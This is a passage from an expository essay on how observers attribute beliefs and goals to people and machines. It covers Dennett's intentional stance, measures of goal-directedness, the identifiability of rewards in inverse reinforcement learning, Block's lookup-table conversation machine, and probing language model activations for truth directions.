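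They tested the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. On three moves in ten, wind pushes it one extra square up. The best policy for reaching the single goal square scored 37.8. When they enlarged the goal to two, three and four squares, the best policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Many policies will reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to.

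MacDermott and colleagues also had a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted each policy. The scores stayed between 32 and 35 however large the goal was. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted it better than the goal it was meant to achieve. A high score therefore doesn't show which goal is the right one. The scores are also only lower bounds, because the search can miss the best utility function. When the goal was a single square, the search found a score of 34.3, although the true goal scores 37.8.

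Random errors reduced the scores sharply. When a policy made 10% of its moves at random, its score for the true goal was only 2.4, while the best goal the network could find scored 26.1. This is probably because imperfect agents in the model make serious mistakes much less often than harmless ones, whereas these policies were just as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system that has a goal may therefore score low because its errors differ from those in the model.

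The score also depends on which outcomes the goal can be about. If the goal can be about the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because we can say the system wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. They avoid the problem by choosing outcomes outside the system, such as its position on the grid, but add that a system may then score low because its goal concerns something nobody thought to measure.

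### Every system has some interpretation

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, though it may be a trivial one, such as that the system wants to do whatever it does.

One test assumes that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. An attribution consists of an imagined environment, which represents what the system believes about the world, and a success signal, which represents its goal. The system aims to make success happen at least once, and it may never find out whether it has. An attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of success in the imagined environment, which doesn't have to resemble the real one.

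This definition makes it easy to find a permissible attribution. If we attribute to a system the belief that it will succeed whatever it does, then every policy is equally good given that belief, and even a stone could count as acting perfectly on it.

We might therefore demand an attribution for which the system's policy is the only optimal one, so that we can predict exactly what the system will do from it. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an attribution exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, that is, involves no randomness. For any deterministic policy, we can attribute to the system the belief that even one departure from that policy would permanently end its chance of success. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal then each of those is optimal too.

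A system with limited abilities can sometimes do best by acting at random. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the full proofs, uses the example of an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off at random half the time at each exit, he has a one in four chance of taking the second, which is the best a driver without a memory can do.

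McGregor and colleagues also show that beliefs attributed in this way needn't change as we would expect. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where pressing button A brings success; if it fails, it enters room Y, where only pressing button B brings success. It can't tell the rooms apart. It should press B, because a second success in room X would be worth nothing. An observer who knew only that the system was probably in room X would expect it to press A. McGregor and colleagues prove that, if the system has no limits on its abilities, a permissible attribution always stays permissible when we update it by Bayes' rule on the assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet.

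We might hope to exclude the trivial interpretations by looking inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had proposed a test of this kind. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to choose actions without seeing the true state of the world, and infers it from signals. Biehl and Virgo assume that we know every internal state of a machine and how its inputs change them. We then need a key that translates each internal state into a belief about the hidden state of the world. The machine counts as an agent with those beliefs if it passes two checks:

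1. Whenever an input changes the machine's state, the new state translates into the belief that Bayes' rule would give.
2. In every state, the machine's output is the best action for an agent with the corresponding belief.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. A value of 0 therefore means certainty that the world is in state 2. At 0, the machine takes action 1, which leaves the world equally likely to be in either state. It then receives a signal that has a probability of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. The machine's number changes to 0.25, which matches the probability of state 1 given by Bayes' rule. The machine takes action 1 if its number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, which E. J. Sondik showed in 1978 to be the best policy for the problem.

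Biehl and Virgo's test gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires exact Bayesian updating, so any system that only approximates it fails. It also requires complete knowledge of how the machine works, which an observer taking the intentional stance usually lacks. But the machine's beliefs can be quite wrong about the real world, because the test checks only that they are consistent with one another.

This test has trivial solutions too. Any deterministic machine can be described as believing that the hidden world is a copy of the machine, which responds to every input as the machine does, and as wanting to take whatever action the copy's state calls for. Under this description, its beliefs always change correctly and its actions are always the best ones, whatever the machine does.

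McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents from their behaviour. It rules out any test based only on whether some set of beliefs and goals fits, but it doesn't affect tests of whether beliefs and goals give a short description. For the robot on the grid, we could say that it believes it must make exactly these 20 moves or fail forever. Stating this belief requires listing the moves, which takes 40 bits, so we would save nothing. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which attributions are more natural or useful, and suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can compute.

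### Changing what an action does

A system may do the best thing by accident, so *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

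"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), so it goes right. If the mouse wants the cheese, it should switch to going left when we usually put the cheese on the left, or when we make the ice so slippery that it ends up on the wrong side three times in four.

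The test needs a list of variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, and a way to change the rule that determines each one. Researchers change one rule at a time, hold the others fixed and check whether the mouse's way of choosing changes. The mouse has to be able to learn about the change, for example over many trials.

Another experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose researchers change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The test produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent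 responds optimally to every change.

Kenton and colleagues' definition classifies some systems very differently from the tests based on compression. If a cooler replaced the heater, a thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent under this definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that produced it counts as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a machine-learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts. AlphaGo's network would therefore usually fail their test after training, although Orseau and colleagues use it as a clear case where describing a system by its goals is useful.

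Moving the obstacle on the grid is a mild test of the same kind, since it changes what happens when the robot tries to go right from its starting cell. A robot with a fixed policy might pass if it can see obstacles and its designers trained it on many layouts. It would probably fail if we rewired its controls so that "left" moved it right. A test gives stronger evidence when the changes are less like the robot's training.

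The test can also find goals that designers thought they had removed. Critics worry that recommender systems, which choose what people see online, push users towards opinions that make their clicks easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if designers build this model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, which in turn changes what the system learns to recommend. The system may therefore still be adapting to its own influence on people.

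The test fails in some cases that break its assumptions. If a person and a robot share a goal, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent. The test also misses an agent whose choices affect its own success only through the way another agent responds to its policy. The result also depends on which variables are included. If we left out the cheese, the test would identify the mouse's goal as being in a certain position. MacDermott and colleagues add that the algorithm finds an agent only if researchers explicitly include the rules behind the variables, even when a model without them describes the same mouse.

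McGregor and colleagues' theorem still applies to a test that changes the environment, because a policy already covers how the system would respond to every change it can detect. Someone could still describe the robot by listing a separate fixed route for each layout of the grid. But if each route takes 8.3 bits to state, ten layouts take 83 bits, while the target still takes 6.6. The list also can't be used to predict the robot's route in an eleventh layout. Changing the environment is therefore useful even if description length is the only criterion, because it lengthens the poorer description.

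### Ability, difficulty and other agents

A system can also fail a test because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Tom Everitt and others that first measures a system's abilities separately, then compares what it achieves with the best that a system with those abilities could do. For example, a robot that can't plan more than five steps ahead shouldn't be rated less goal-directed for missing a shortcut that takes ten steps of planning to find.

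*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines capability tests with changes to a grid, some of which leave the task exactly as difficult as before. For example, if we mirrored our robot's grid from left to right, the shortest route would still be 18 moves. If the robot then did much worse, we would suspect that it had learnt particular movements instead of pursuing the target. The researchers also set tasks with several goals and check whether they can read information about the goal from the system's internal activity.

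Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such refinements can make goal-directedness an objective measurement. They imagine a mouse that wants cheese in a maze that contains none. No move brings it closer to cheese, so we can't distinguish its search from aimless wandering, and MEG is zero whatever it does. MEG is also zero if we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases show that a single environment may provide no evidence about a goal, but we can still look for evidence by putting the cheese back and observing the mouse again.

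Their example of two mice is harder. If both want the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. To predict what a rational mouse would do, an observer has to work out what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The intentional stance is supposed to save effort, but the formal version becomes impractical in the kind of situation that people handle every day.

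Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits a particular modelling framework. They are right that the observer chooses the variables, the candidate goals and the rival descriptions, and that different choices can reverse the result, as they did for the triangle that changed its target. But observers who agree on these choices will calculate the same number of bits from the same record, whatever they think of the system. Dennett claimed this kind of objectivity for the intentional stance.

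## When different beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour

Observers who count bits in the same way may still find that two attributions with different beliefs or goals do equally well. Dennett thought that in some such cases neither attribution is the correct one, because no further fact decides between them. This claim, which philosophers call indeterminacy, is stronger than saying that the answer exists but we can't find it.

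### Two accounts of Ella

Dennett imagines two people, again called Brown and Jones, who each work out what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Their accounts agree in outline but differ on many details because they idealise her differently. Both bet on what she will do next. When they make the same bet and lose, both attribute the loss to noise. When they bet differently, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, with no pattern that either could use to improve his account.

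Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees. Dennett says that even if she does kill herself, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better. Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

An invented example shows why one dramatic success proves little. Suppose the two men make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 900, of which 810 come true, and each man is right about 50 of the other 100. Each is therefore right 86% of the time, and using either account shortens the record from 1,000 bits to 584. If each man was 86% confident of his prediction about her suicide, her death would multiply the odds in favour of Brown's account by about six (0.86 ÷ 0.14). Her ordering steak could multiply the odds in favour of Jones's account by the same factor.

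In Ella's last seconds, the evidence would come to strongly favour Brown's interpretation. Dennett accepts this, and adds that someone who had studied her in enough detail might have foreseen her death much earlier. But that person would have used the design stance or the physical stance. Brown and Jones both chose to ignore such details so that they could make practical predictions.

Dennett thinks some failures show that an account is wrong. If Jones had to say that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates because of some fantasy, his account would be wrong.

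A third observer could do better than either man by keeping both accounts and treating each of their disagreements as a coin toss. The record would then take 522 bits, a saving of 62. Stating a second account of Ella would probably take more bits than that, but the saving grows with the number of predictions and would eventually be large enough. This observer would give even odds on her suicide and wouldn't credit her with a settled intention either way. That fits Dennett's view that neither man is right about her intention, but it also means that an observer can give a better account than theirs while still taking the intentional stance.

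### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson also thought that several interpretations of a person could be equally good, but he found this harmless. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and having two scales doesn't make temperature any less real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he cared about the overall pattern in what someone says and does, which stays the same across all the adequate interpretations.

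*Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* (Gross, 2012) adapts one of Davidson's examples. A woman calls something green when her interpreter expected her to call it blue. He could conclude that she is mistaken about the colour, or that her word "green" also covers bluish shades and what she said is true. Davidson holds that if all the other evidence fits both readings, neither leaves anything out.

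Dennett thinks the comparison with temperature understates the problem. A forecast in Fahrenheit never conflicts with the same forecast in Celsius, because a formula converts one into the other. Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella can't be converted this way, and they give different predictions about whether she will live.

Davidson and Dennett both built on W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour. If they say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", as long as the linguist adjusts the translation of other words to match. Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them correct. Davidson and Dennett extend this from words to beliefs. The extension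 doesn't depend on Quine being right about language, since Jonathan Bennett rejects Quine's thesis but agrees with Dennett that some beliefs are indeterminate.

Ella might be able to settle the matter herself. The philosophers Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig argue against Davidson that people know their own thoughts without studying their own behaviour, so one interpretation could be right even if an outside observer can't tell which. Gross replies that a person's reports about herself also need interpreting. If the woman says "By 'green' I mean green, not bluish", both interpretations can count her as right, because each applies its own reading to this sentence too. The reply is weaker in Ella's case, because if she sincerely says that she is going to kill herself, Jones would need a very strained reading of her words to make them fit his account.

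### The diner who always gets what she hates

Dennett doesn't spell out the two accounts of Ella, so it is hard to check whether they could really tie. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe rival attributions that we can write down in full. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers from someone's behaviour a reward function R, a set of numbers for how much the person values each action in each situation. The person also has a planner p, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees at most her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation. A pair of planner and reward function fits if

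p(R) = π

Suppose Ella always orders steak when the menu offers steak and lobster. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for steak | Reward for lobster | What she orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Steak |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Steak |
| Indifferent: picks steak whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Steak |

The same construction works for any policy, however complicated. Any reward function fits the policy if we combine it with an indifferent planner, one whose output doesn't depend on the reward function.

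Someone betting on Ella's order doesn't need to know which of these pairs is right, but a friend who wants to order for her does. If the friend chooses steak and Ella is anti-rational, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin would limit the expected loss to 1, whichever dish she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that someone who knows nothing about the reward function can't guarantee an expected loss of less than half the worst possible loss.

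### Why the simplest pair isn't the right one

Although the anti-rational diner seems contrived, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude her by choosing the simplest pair, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. We can turn a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

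Conversely, we can build three odd pairs of planner and reward function from the policy with very little extra code. In the first, the planner follows the policy and ignores rewards. In the second, the planner picks the action with the highest reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. In the third, the planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function gives the lowest reward to whatever the person does. All three are about as simple as a pair that fits the behaviour can be.

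We can still describe a robot's moves more briefly by naming the corner it is heading for. The shortest program for those moves may well contain the corner and a method of finding the shortest route there. But when we split the description into a planner and a reward function, we can put that whole program in the planner and leave the reward function empty. This description is just as short, and it gives the robot no goals.

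Reversing the intended pair also gives a reading that is simple to describe, because it takes only two minus signs. If each sign adds one bit to the description, a preference for simplicity would favour the ordinary reading by four to one. More observations could not change those odds, because both readings give the same probability to everything the person does.

The intended pair is probably longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program for the policy only has to reproduce these choices, while the intended pair must also separate what each person really thought the chocolate was worth from the effect of the digits.

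Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture and support it with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary. For example, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The other steps still hold if we count a program's running time as well as its length, as Levin's measure does.

### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't learn these from behaviour alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone wants. We make two of them when we follow Dennett's recipe, treating the system as rational and starting from desires such as survival and food. These two assumptions rule out the anti-rational and indifferent diners. But if rationality is an assumption,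 then we infer "she wants steak" from that assumption as well as from her behaviour.

Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, like the imperfect agents in the model behind the MEG score. Suppose Ella orders steak four times in five. Her rationality β multiplied by the difference in reward between the dishes must then equal log 4, or about 1.39. She might care a lot and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes, points out this trade-off and warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because he wrongly thinks it is closed would seem to dislike the bridge.

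Some ambiguity remains even if we know exactly how the agent plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that behaviour in a known environment identifies a reward function only up to changes of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s is the present situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, γ measures how much future rewards count, and Φ can give any value to each situation. Suppose future rewards count fully and a robot gets 10 points for reaching its target. We could add 5 points for entering a certain cell on the way and take them back when it leaves. Every complete route would still earn the same total as before, so we can't tell from the robot's choice of route whether it likes that cell. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider range of problems, and adds that rewards in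 situations the agent never reaches can't be identified either.

These theorems assume that we have the right model of the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the ambiguity under three common models and examine what happens when the model is wrong. They expect it always to be somewhat wrong for people, who don't weigh risks and future rewards as the usual models assume. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. We can't tell from the calculation alone that the model is wrong, because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, a wrong model can still produce a well-defined reward that isn't the agent's own.

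Better psychology therefore helps, but psychologists face the same problem, because they can't decide that a choice was a mistake without assuming something about what the person wanted.

### Observation in many environments

Many of the remaining ambiguities disappear if we can change the environment. We could wall off the robot's target to find out whether it likes the halfway cell. A robot that earns 5 points for entering that cell would go there and stay, while one that cares only about the target would have no reason to. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity of rewards.

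Identifying the exact reward may also be unnecessary. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the training environments work in sufficiently different ways, the inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer to new environments even when it isn't unique. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise presents a way to look for a reward that would lead to roughly the same best replies to an opponent, rather than the player's exact reward. But even this can be impossible if we only ever see one fixed pair of strategies.

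Bennett uses the same method when an animal's goal may concern what others believe. A monkey gives a leopard call and its companions climb trees. It may want them to believe that a leopard is near, or it may just want them to climb. To find out, we need situations in which knowing about the leopard would help the companions but they wouldn't need to climb, such as when they are already in a tree and should stay there. If the monkey calls in those situations too, only the first attribution covers all the cases.

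How much a new environment can reveal is clear from an example in Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. We know that it wants patients to do well, that it always chooses what it believes is best, and that it has learnt exactly how each treatment works on its present patients. The hospital then considers using it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the world fit everything the AI has seen, but they disagree about these new patients:

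| Patients | Success with A | Success with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present patients, on both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B for the new patients if it has learnt the first model and A if it has learnt the second. We can't tell from its present behaviour which model it has learnt, even though we know its goal and how it plans. Bellot and colleagues prove that we can narrow the range of possible choices by observing an AI that has learnt several environments. But if the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any choice.

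Some beliefs still cannot be inferred from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair if it believes that each person would have done equally well as a member of another group. They prove that this belief is compatible with any behaviour in the environment the AI has learnt, so behaviour there cannot show that the AI intends to be unfair.

New environments also don't help an observer tell the anti-rational diner from the rational one. She would order the same dish as the rational diner from every menu, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the whole policy unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly from the start.

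### Evidence from inside

Two people with the same policy may arrive at their choices by different processes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident betting that he has the stronger hand.

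If Alice were a computer program, we could tell the two motives apart by reading her code. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is over 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is under 50%. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. The states of a human brain have no labels, so we would first have to work out what they represent.

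Evidence about what happens inside a person also challenges Davidson's claim that an observer of behaviour has all the evidence there is about what someone means. Gross suggests that experiments on language processing and the brain could favour one interpretation over another, even when nothing in ordinary speech does.

### Which disagreements have no answer

Experiments can usually decide between two attributions that predict different behaviour in a situation we can set up, as with the monkey's call, the robot's halfway cell and the medical AI's choice for its new patients.

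The rational and anti-rational diners always behave the same way, and they probably don't disagree about anything. Someone who says that Ella hates steak and always chooses what she hates seems to be using "hates" to mean "likes". Davidson's comparison with thermometer scales fits this case, since the second description is like the first with the scale running backwards.

It works less well when only some choices are mistakes. Suppose a man drinks every evening and says that he wishes he didn't. He may love drinking, or he may want to stop and lack the willpower. If he accepted a pill that removes the craving, someone who thinks he loves drinking could call that a mistake too. Description length penalises excuses that we add one at a time, as with the foil-wrapped bullets, but not a reversal of everything at once. Between these extremes, the explanation we choose depends largely on our assumptions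 about what people usually want, and different assumptions would lead his friends to help him in different ways.

The theorems about rewards don't apply directly to Ella, because they assume an observer who knows her policy and a model that fits it exactly. Brown and Jones both accept some errors. Even a small difference in accuracy would break their tie over many predictions. If Jones were right 85% of the time instead of 86%, his account would need about 26 more bits for every 1,000 predictions, which amounts to odds of roughly 50 million to one against it.

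Dennett could answer that Jones's pattern would still be real, as it was when the two men bet on dots, and that Jones might prefer it because it is easier to use. That is a good reason to keep using the less accurate account, but the other still has its accuracy in its favour. The more accurate account could also be wrong about Ella's suicide and right about nearly everything else.

Dennett's stronger claim therefore remains possible, since nobody has shown that one account must always be better than the others. He gives no real case of two equally good accounts, and Bennett, who thinks the argument for some indeterminacy is unanswerable, says he has no idea how much of it there is. As Dennett acknowledges, the claim also depends on Fodor being wrong about the brain. If intentions were formulas written in a language of thought, Ella's brain would either contain the intention to kill herself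 or not, regardless of what anyone could predict from her behaviour.

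## Whether beliefs must match structure inside the system

Fodor holds that each belief is a separate formula in the brain, a view Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism". Dennett imagines testing it with a "syntactoscope", an instrument that would detect the formulas by their form alone.

Dennett's first set of frames fits Fodor's view, because the program started from perfect bar code and then added noise. On that view, the process in the brain is as orderly as the bar code, but slips, distractions and the observer's mistakes partly hide it. If the brain contained no such formulas, Fodor would say that we can learn nothing about reality from the success of folk psychology.

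### Sharp edges from a blur

Dennett made a second set of frames to show that a clean pattern can come from a process that contains no clean pattern. He began with five blurred bands, in which black dots are most common in columns 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and become gradually rarer on either side. His program repeatedly places a narrow window, three dots high, at a random position on the frame and gives all three dots inside it the majority colour. After many repetitions the bands have fairly sharp edges, although no instruction in the program refers to an edge.

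The arithmetic of voting explains why. If each dot in part of a column has a probability p of being black, the probability that at least two out of three are black is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

A 70% chance of black becomes 78% after one round of voting, 88% after two and 96% after three. A 30% chance falls to 22%, 12% and 4%. These figures treat the dots as independent in every round, which is only roughly true. Most columns therefore end up almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with an edge wherever the chance of black crosses 50%.

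Dennett and Churchland think that talk of beliefs becomes clear-cut when speakers put states that vary by degree into words. For example, a woman who is fairly inclined to think the shop is open says "It's open", and we credit her with a definite belief.

Selection can also produce order. Evolution and learning favour good ways of reasoning, so a person's thoughts may follow a rule of logic closely even if her brain contains no statement of the rule. Birds' wings fit the principles of aerodynamics in the same way. Dennett quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would usually be absurd as a description of what goes on in people's minds, but valued it for describing "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

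An observer can still tell the two kinds of frame apart. In the first kind, the edges almost always fall after every tenth dot, while in the second they often fall a dot too early or too late. Dennett says that it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both as bar code, but using it can save many bits. Suppose that a frame of the second kind differs from bar code in 45 dots, all of them next to an edge. An observer who expects errors anywhere needs about 258 bits to record them. Only 160 of the 900 dots lie next to an edge, so an observer who knows that errors occur only there needs about 137 bits.

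Studying the errors of folk psychology in the same way could test Fodor's view, though not decisively. If beliefs are blurred at the level of the brain, our predictions should fail most often in borderline cases, such as the woman who is only fairly inclined to think that the shop is open. She might set out for it but not bother to take a bag. Fodor could answer that she has a definite belief that the shop is probably open. Dennett argues that Fodor's realism goes far beyond the evidence, because the success of folk psychology doesn't require formulas in the brain, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it.

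### A machine that looks up its replies

If a clean pattern of behaviour is enough for belief, it shouldn't matter what produces the pattern. The philosopher Ned Block thinks it does matter, at least for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) considers a definition based on Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation. The definition says that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

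He then imagines a machine that has this capacity. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through all of them and records those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

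Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and stored it as the reply to that exact conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method.

Block thinks that if programmers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its programmers'. He also allows that intelligent beings, such as Martians, might process information quite differently from humans. He argues only that some kinds of processing lack the richness intelligence requires, and admits that he can't say exactly what that richness is.

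Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that we can tell from the machine's linguistic behaviour that it is not intelligent, without knowing about its inner processes. For example, it runs out of replies after an hour. Block points out that the programmers could prepare for a test of any length, but a conversation longer than the one they prepared for would still expose the machine.

Block says that the set of conversations is very large but finite. A fast typist manages about 60 words a minute, or 3,600 an hour. If the human types half of these and has on average ten choices for each word, there are roughly 10¹⁸⁰⁰ different sequences of remarks the human could make in an hour, and the machine needs a stored reply for each. Even a five-minute conversation, with 150 words from the human, would require 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Ten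 choices is a low estimate, because the human can type nonsense.

Dennett's criterion applies to the machine's behaviour, which has a short description even though the list that produces it is so long. Anyone who knows Aunt Bertha can predict the machine's replies from what she believes and wants, as easily as they could predict hers. On Dennett's account, the machine would therefore have her beliefs. Someone who shares Block's intuition will take this as a reason to reject the account. Millhouse's criterion might count against the machine having beliefs, since the program that translates its states into beliefs would have to do nearly all the computation.

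Block's table is too large for anyone ever to build. A language model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 10¹² bits, so it can't contain a separate reply for every conversation. It has to produce most of its replies from something far shorter than a full list, by exploiting regularities in language and in what people talk about. Block asked whether an unintelligent mechanism could in principle converse well, and the table's size doesn't settle that. But we can also ask what sort of mechanism a machine of realistic size would need to converse well. It can't be Block's table, but it could still be a large collection of rules of thumb that contains nothing like a belief.

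### How a pattern can be a cause

Dennett holds that beliefs can cause behaviour even if they are patterns in it. Several readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought he was arguing the opposite, that neurons cause all the behaviour and beliefs are by-products with no effects. He replies that their idea of causation is too simple, and returns to the "Free Lunch" sign, this time comparing the sign in a New York restaurant with the same sign in a Tokyo restaurant.

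Suppose that the English sign draws 40 people in New York and 10 in Tokyo, that a Japanese translation draws 5 in New York and 40 in Tokyo, and that changing the typeface or colour makes hardly any difference. The two most successful signs look nothing alike, but both lead people who pass them to believe that lunch is free. A restaurant owner who wants a crowd should therefore think about what passers-by will believe rather than the shapes of the letters.

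This reasoning fits an interventionist account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other influences fixed, would change the second. Dennett similarly describes a causal power as a difference that makes a later difference, which researchers can test by manipulating variables. But he also writes that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a causal power, which goes too far if it covers every predictive pattern. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, so we need the experiment with the signs as well as the successful predictions.

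For anyone who wants to change what the crowd does, the belief that lunch was free is a more useful cause to name than the state of each passer-by's neurons. A critic could object that the neural state was already enough to make him walk in, and that may be true, but many slightly different states would have had the same result as long as he still believed lunch was free. If he had stopped believing it, he would probably have walked on.

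The experiment with the signs changes beliefs only from outside, which is a weakness because a sign that alters what people believe may also alter their mood or remind them that they are hungry. In a language model, researchers can change an internal state directly and see what happens to the output.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through layers that each change the numbers. The final list determines the probability of each possible next word. Researchers can read and alter every number, a level of access that neuroscientists do not have to a brain.

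A probe is a small separate program that tries to work out from the activations whether some feature is present. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare it to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about. The probe never sees the sentence itself. A simple version, called a linear probe, calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

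Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Researchers give the probe activations from many sentences they know to be true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and adjust w and b until the probe labels the sentences well. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction if statements further along it are more likely to be true.

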